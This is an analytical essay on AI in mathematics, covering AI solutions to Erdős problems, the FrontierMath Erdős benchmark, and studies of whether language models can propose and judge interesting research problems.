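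The figure of nine depends on what counts as a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, their paper on a later test, that the agent had proved or disproved nine Lean statements belonging to seven problems, and had unambiguously resolved only four of them. For two others it had settled some parts or a variant, and those problems are still open. The last, Problem 741, uses the word "density", which can mean several things. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open. Lean guaranteed that each proof was correct, but a person had to decide which reading of Erdős's question to use.

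In both sweeps, the AI systems failed on nearly all the problems. Even a low success rate yields many solutions if the list is long and each attempt takes little effort. Tao argued in January that this makes AI well suited to the "long tail" of obscure Erdős problems, many of which have straightforward solutions. A mathematician is unlikely to spend a month on each of 700 questions to find the few easy ones. Bloom and Adamczewski similarly wrote that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with slight changes to well-known techniques.

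By then mathematicians were also arguing about whether the problems were worth solving, which is a question of taste. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that most Erdős problems stand alone and that solving one need not have broader implications. Carlo Pagano, who had worked with DeepMind on several of them, said they "are not great in some sense" and wanted to try problems of wider interest. In the same article Daniel Litt complained that certain corners of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result, a complaint that would apply equally to results on good problems.

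GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Problem 1196 was harder to dismiss. The problem concerns the possible size of primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), people had worked on it for 60 years without success, starting from Erdős's own probabilistic approach. Price gave the model only the problem statement, and it used a different approach to produce a proof less than a page long. Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs.

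This is some evidence of taste in choosing an approach, although a model that tries many routes may also reach an elegant one by luck. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such proofs himself. He and Barreto found mathematicians who could, and in May they published a paper on the problem with Lichtman, Tao and others.

When OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture that month, it also published comments from Bloom and other mathematicians. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* took this as a sign that the company had learned from the October episode.

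### Bloom's selection of 68 problems

Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, because its problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. In August 2026, when 652 were still open, he chose 68 for FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark he developed with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI. He looked for the most difficult and interesting problems. Each had to be one whose solution, if a person found it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal and would interest many people in the field.

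He and Adamczewski call this "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the 68 problems, for instance, are about Sidon sets (sets in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum), a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom. Where a problem could mean several things, Bloom picked the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first scores. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra solved three more with larger budgets and repeated attempts, but these did not count towards its score. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

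DeepMind's agent had solved a similar share of problems a few months earlier at a similar cost per problem, but nobody had chosen those problems for difficulty or interest. Astra's 3% is therefore a much stronger result than it looks. The score also underestimates the model's mathematical ability because the model had to write its proofs in Lean. Translating the 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code.

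One of the five problems that Astra solved was Problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, though the largest number in the second set is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets known before, it was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that the percentage can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

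According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's mass release that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, so it can't be compared with Astra's 3%, but it shows how quickly AI moved from obscure problems to the ones Bloom had picked as the best.

Adamczewski and Bloom write that the benchmark "measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them". They add that in much of research, finding the right question is the harder part. They quote Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the crucial intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. The benchmark gives the model a finished statement, so the model does not have to do that work.

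The list could also be used to test a model's taste by asking it to choose the best 68 of the 652 open problems and comparing its choice with Bloom's. Agreement would not prove much, since a model could do fairly well by picking the problems that mathematicians cite most. It would be more informative to test whether the model could pick out obscure problems that later led to further research.

People also have to judge how valuable the solutions are. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proofs of Astra's five results as certainly correct but not yet properly "digested". While trying to understand the disproof of Problem 1, Bloom rewrote the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. Experts will need some time to work out which of the five proofs contain significant new ideas.

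Some mathematicians have lost interest in the problems. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." His reason is unrelated to whether the problems are good. Tao has stepped back from the website's community to get other work done. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and is one of the website's most active contributors, thinks that LLMs are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but he carries on because he enjoys it. He simplifies and generalises the LLMs' proofs, and strangers now write to invite him to think about a problem with them.

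## Experiments in which AI proposes the problems

People posed every problem on Bloom's website, but computer programs have also been posing problems for decades. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*. Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, found unexpected patterns in networks of dots and lines, and these patterns later proved useful in chemistry. The Ramanujan Machine proposed surprisingly simple formulas for mathematical constants. Both programs were specialised, whereas an LLM can propose a problem in any field. Since 2024, several groups have asked LLMs to do this and have found it much easier to get proposals than to tell whether they are good.

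### Conjectures that a computer can test

A computer can discard some bad conjectures by finding counterexamples. In *Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs*, Chuharski, Collins and Meringolo (2024) tried this on conjectures generated by versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They chose a topic so obscure that GPT-4 replied that it didn't exist. The topic, solubilizers, comes from group theory, which studies groups, or collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. A group is soluble, roughly, if one can build it up from groups in which the order of the operations doesn't matter. The solubilizer of an operation is the set of operations in the same group that each generate a soluble group when paired with it.

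The researchers gave each model the literature on solubilizers and asked it for a conjecture and a program to look for counterexamples in particular groups. When the program found one, they added the failed conjecture to the prompt and asked again. They obtained 420 different conjectures. The checking program didn't run for 271 of them, another 109 were false, and 40 survived. The survivors make up 9.5% of all the conjectures and 27% of the 149 that a program tested.

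A surviving conjecture could still be false in some other group, or dull. ChatGPT, for example, produced several separate conjectures ruling out particular sizes for a solubilizer. Chuharski and colleagues concluded that LLMs could help with preliminary work on a new concept but should not be expected to conjecture anything profound. The models they used are now more than two years old.

*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) describes a newer system, HypothesiX, which used GPT-5 to produce 78 conjectures about prime numbers. Das acknowledges that some are wrong but doesn't say how many, so we can't compare its success rate with the earlier system's. Most of the discussion concerns one conjecture about twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Das had asked for an inequality about them that was "simple yet non-trivial".

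The conjecture builds on a sound way to limit the number of twin prime pairs. Apart from 3 and 5, the smaller prime in every pair leaves remainder 5 when divided by 6, and the larger leaves remainder 1. Up to 100, 12 primes leave remainder 5 and 11 leave remainder 1, so there can be at most 11 such pairs (there are seven). Dividing by a larger number Q, such as 30 or 210, sorts the primes into more groups. Each suitable pair of groups has a limit, and adding these limits gives a limit on the total. HypothesiX conjectured that, for any x of at least 7, the number of twin pairs up to x is at most this total limit plus 2.

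Das checked this for Q = 30 and Q = 210 with x up to a million, thought it was probably true, and judged it almost as hard to prove as a famous obstacle in number theory. But it is false for the next number in the series, Q = 2310, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11. The limit excludes primes that divide Q. The only prime up to 13 that doesn't divide 2310 is 13, which can't form a pair alone, so the limit is 0, but there are three twin pairs up to 13: 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 11 and 13.

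Das did mention that the 2 might be too small for larger Q. Replacing it with a number that may depend on Q makes the statement true, and Das gives a short proof. HypothesiX therefore produced a new definition and an easy theorem, and the part of the conjecture that looked hard was a mistake.

### Problems that AI also judged

Das also tried to score automatically how likely a conjecture is to inspire research. Das rated 18 well-known open problems about primes from 1 to 10 on six features, such as how many other results build on them. The program gives a new conjecture a weighted average of the ratings of the problems it most resembles in wording. The final score measures how unusual these ratings are. The Riemann hypothesis scores 1 by design, while Chowla's conjecture, which Das calls "widely regarded as harder and deeper", scores 0. The false conjecture about twin primes scored between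 two of the best-known open problems in the field, but its ratings came from those two problems, so the score is little evidence of its own value.

In July 2026 Wong, Zeng and colleagues went further in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, described in its subtitle as a quest for the next Riemann hypothesis. They had GPT Pro propose 20 candidate conjectures and score them for how fundamental, new and significant they were, then translated them into Lean. All 20 were valid Lean statements, and Lean's automatic tools could not find any of them in its library or prove any of them. Wong and colleagues count both failures as good signs.

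The Lean statements contain almost no mathematics, however. Each one has the form "if an object belongs to a labelled class and has certain labelled properties, then a labelled relation holds". Lean has no information about what the labels mean, so its tools could hardly have proved any of the statements. One candidate that passed was a list of possible research areas, which the paper describes as "not a single conjecture". GPT Pro gave it only 2 out of 10 on every scale, so its scores were more informative than the Lean checks. But the paper reports no mathematician's opinion of the candidates, and the experiments did not test whether any were true.

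In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) also had one AI model judge another's proposals, but they personally looked at the results. They listed 200 research directions in their field, differential geometry (the study of curved spaces). For each direction, one model proposed problems and a second model criticised them until it accepted them. Both models were told that a good problem shows deep insight, connects different fields and is simple to state. The procedure produced 665 problems.

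One of the two problems they print is about exotic spheres. You can match an exotic sphere point for point with an ordinary sphere of the same dimension without tearing it, but every such matching has a kink somewhere. The problem also involves spaces that go on forever and are nowhere saddle-shaped. Every such space has a finite core, called its soul, from which the rest extends outwards. For example, the soul of an infinitely long cylinder is a circle around it. The problem is whether an exotic sphere can be a soul.

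The problem is easy in this form. Karsten Grove and Wolfgang Ziller showed in 2000 that some exotic spheres can themselves have a shape that is nowhere like a saddle. If you extend one of these spheres along a straight line, as you would extend a circle to make a cylinder, you get a space whose soul is that sphere. The problem also includes a harder version, in which the space must twist as it extends outwards, like a Möbius strip. The text treats the two versions as equivalent, and the second model accepted it.

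Chen and Jiang write that, as far as they know, nobody has studied this problem. They report that "human verification" showed many of the 665 problems to be unknown to experts and to have "unique research value", but they don't say who checked them or how many failed. They had no blind ratings and no human-posed problems for comparison. A problem can also be unknown without being good, as Tao's example of a digit of pi shows.

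They call the problems "not so exciting" because none of them resembles the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional spaces that took a century to answer. Hardly any mathematician ever poses a problem like that. It would be more useful to know how the 665 problems compare with those a good supervisor suggests to doctoral students.

### What people and LLMs find interesting

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate problems that came from competitions rather than from AI. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person spent at least a minute thinking about each of ten problems and rated how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. Twelve LLMs rated the same problems.

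The LLMs' average ratings predicted 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average interest across problems. When the researchers split the people in half, one half's ratings predicted 72% of the variation in the other's. The best LLMs therefore predicted people's average interest about as well as other people's ratings did. But with only 18 problems, the true figure for the two halves could be anywhere from 53% to 87%.

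The LLMs differed from people in how they related interest to difficulty. Difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest for the average participant, but at least 90% for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models rated problems almost as if "interesting" meant "difficult". That would be a bad way to choose research problems, since hopeless questions are also difficult.

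The LLMs' answers also varied less than people's. The researchers asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, matter in a problem. The contestants' answers for each quality ranged from "not important" to "very important", but most of the LLMs gave only one or two different answers when asked 50 times. Models that were better at mathematics were no better at reproducing the range of people's tastes. In the online study, the small model Mistral 7B came closest to the spread of people's ratings, and OpenAI's much more capable o3 was furthest from it.

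Mishra and colleagues then had three LLMs write 90 competition problems, and removed the invalid ones by hand. Thirty new participants, who didn't know that an AI had written the problems, gave them average scores of 59 to 63, depending on the model. The participants rated only AI-written problems, so it is hard to tell whether a person would have written better ones.

The LLMs, including those that had agreed with people about existing problems, were much worse at judging these new ones. Even the best LLM's ratings predicted only about 11% of the variation in people's ratings, which could easily be due to chance.

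Competition problems are a weak stand-in for research problems. A contestant can enjoy a competition problem for its own sake, but nobody can tell in a minute how much mathematicians would learn from a research problem. The participants were also not research mathematicians, and the paper acknowledges that experts may find different things interesting.

### Why posing is hard to test

Lean can check a proof at once, but it can take years to find out whether a problem was worth posing, because someone has to work on it and others then have to use what that person learned. Even a solution may be disappointing. In *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, an early 2026 interview in The Star that first appeared in The New York Times, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University explains that mathematicians tend to judge a result by the questions it raises. A conjecture may open up a field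 if it turns out one way, but leave nothing more to ask if it turns out the other.

Abouzaid helps organise First Proof, which tests AI on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. His colleague Lauren Williams of Harvard University divides research into three parts: finding a big question, breaking it into smaller ones, and answering those. First Proof tests only the third part because it is the easiest to measure. In *First Proof Second Batch* (June 2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues wrote that discovering interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving the conjectures. But they had no "concrete proposals" for an experiment to measure whether AI can make such discoveries.

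In the third batch, in October, the AI systems again received ten problems that mathematicians had already solved without publishing the solutions, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Reviewers scored the answers for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. First Proof (2026) announced that the best system answered nine of the ten problems correctly and that each problem was solved by at least one system. A test of this kind will soon be too easy, and there is still no test for the first two parts of Williams's list.

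AI could perhaps shorten the wait. If a model can solve a newly proposed problem within a day, mathematicians can start checking right away whether the solution contains a method they can use elsewhere. They would still need time to understand the solution, and this would work only for problems the model can solve. But it would be a better test than asking another model whether the problem is profound.

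One existing standard is the Birch test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls that he and others proposed it half-jokingly at a conference in Cambridge in 2023. To pass, an AI must make a discovery without human help, the discovery must be concrete enough to state as a conjecture, and it must be hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. The last condition makes the test demanding but slow to apply.

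Das argues that the twin-prime conjecture from HypothesiX meets all three conditions. Das's evidence for the third is that the conjecture led to four further problems, all of which Das formulated in the same paper. Five months later, Yang-Hui He wrote that no major conjecture by an AI had yet met all three conditions.

He was involved in one of the near misses. In 2022 he and three colleagues used AI to analyse large collections of elliptic curves, a kind of equation that is central to number theory. They noticed that certain averages rise and fall in waves, which reminded them of a flock of starlings. The resulting conjecture meets the third condition, because number theorists are still working on it, but fails the first, because people guided the discovery. This is good evidence that AI can help mathematicians find a fruitful question, but it took several years to accumulate, and it doesn't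 show that AI could have found the question alone.

### Who decides which problems matter

Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who helped to start First Proof, was sceptical in early 2026. According to The Star, when a high school student asked him whether AI would make mathematicians useless, he replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" and that he hadn't seen "any plausible example" of an LLM producing a genuinely new idea or concept.

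The claim about ideas is now hard to defend. In First Proof's second batch, one system solved a problem about stochastic partial differential equations, the subject for which Hairer won his medal, with a new approach that impressed the referees. The claim about concepts is easier to defend. HypothesiX did define something new, but a useful concept is one that other people adopt, and there is little sign so far that they have adopted this one.

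Yang-Hui He has become more open to the idea that AI could pose important problems. In June he and his co-authors wrote that AI systems lack taste and that most of their conjectures are trivial, already known or false. By November he described himself as "more neutral" than colleagues who think AI can never be creative enough to found new fields. He argued that solving open problems already takes creativity, and that many such steps could add up to a new field. But he also wrote that a human must decide what is worth asking.

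The main change between June and November was that AI had solved many more problems. By his own account, no AI had posed a major one. His argument is a good reason not to rule that out, since finding a proof often involves inventing smaller questions. But those questions, like AlphaProof's variations, are meant to help prove a given statement, and there is no such statement to guide the questions that start a new field.

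In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post of 4 December on Scott Aaronson's blog, the Princeton University computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) writes that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", even if it gets very good at proposing questions. He argues that most theorems have no direct practical use, so their significance comes from the value people assign to them. When proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians are entitled to change what they value, just as the price of gold would fall if someone invented alchemy.

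Braverman is right that mathematicians have the authority to decide what they care about, but someone without that authority can still propose a problem they come to care about. Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, and other mathematicians decided which ones deserved their time. An AI would be in the same position. If mathematicians chose some of its problems without knowing where they came from, and learned a great deal from them, the AI would have posed good problems without taking away any of the mathematicians' authority. Mathematicians would be within their rights to refuse to work on any problem from an AI, but their refusal wouldn't show that the problems were bad.

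Mathematicians can agree to value a problem, but their agreement can't make it lead to a new method or connect two fields. They find out whether it will by working on it, and someone else, or an AI, may have predicted this better than they did.

Mathematicians could also lose some of their authority in practice, even if they keep the final say. Braverman suggests using AI to help explore and evaluate questions, and mathematicians would probably have to do this if they faced thousands of proposals. A mathematician who chooses from a shortlist of ten can then choose only among problems the AI has picked.
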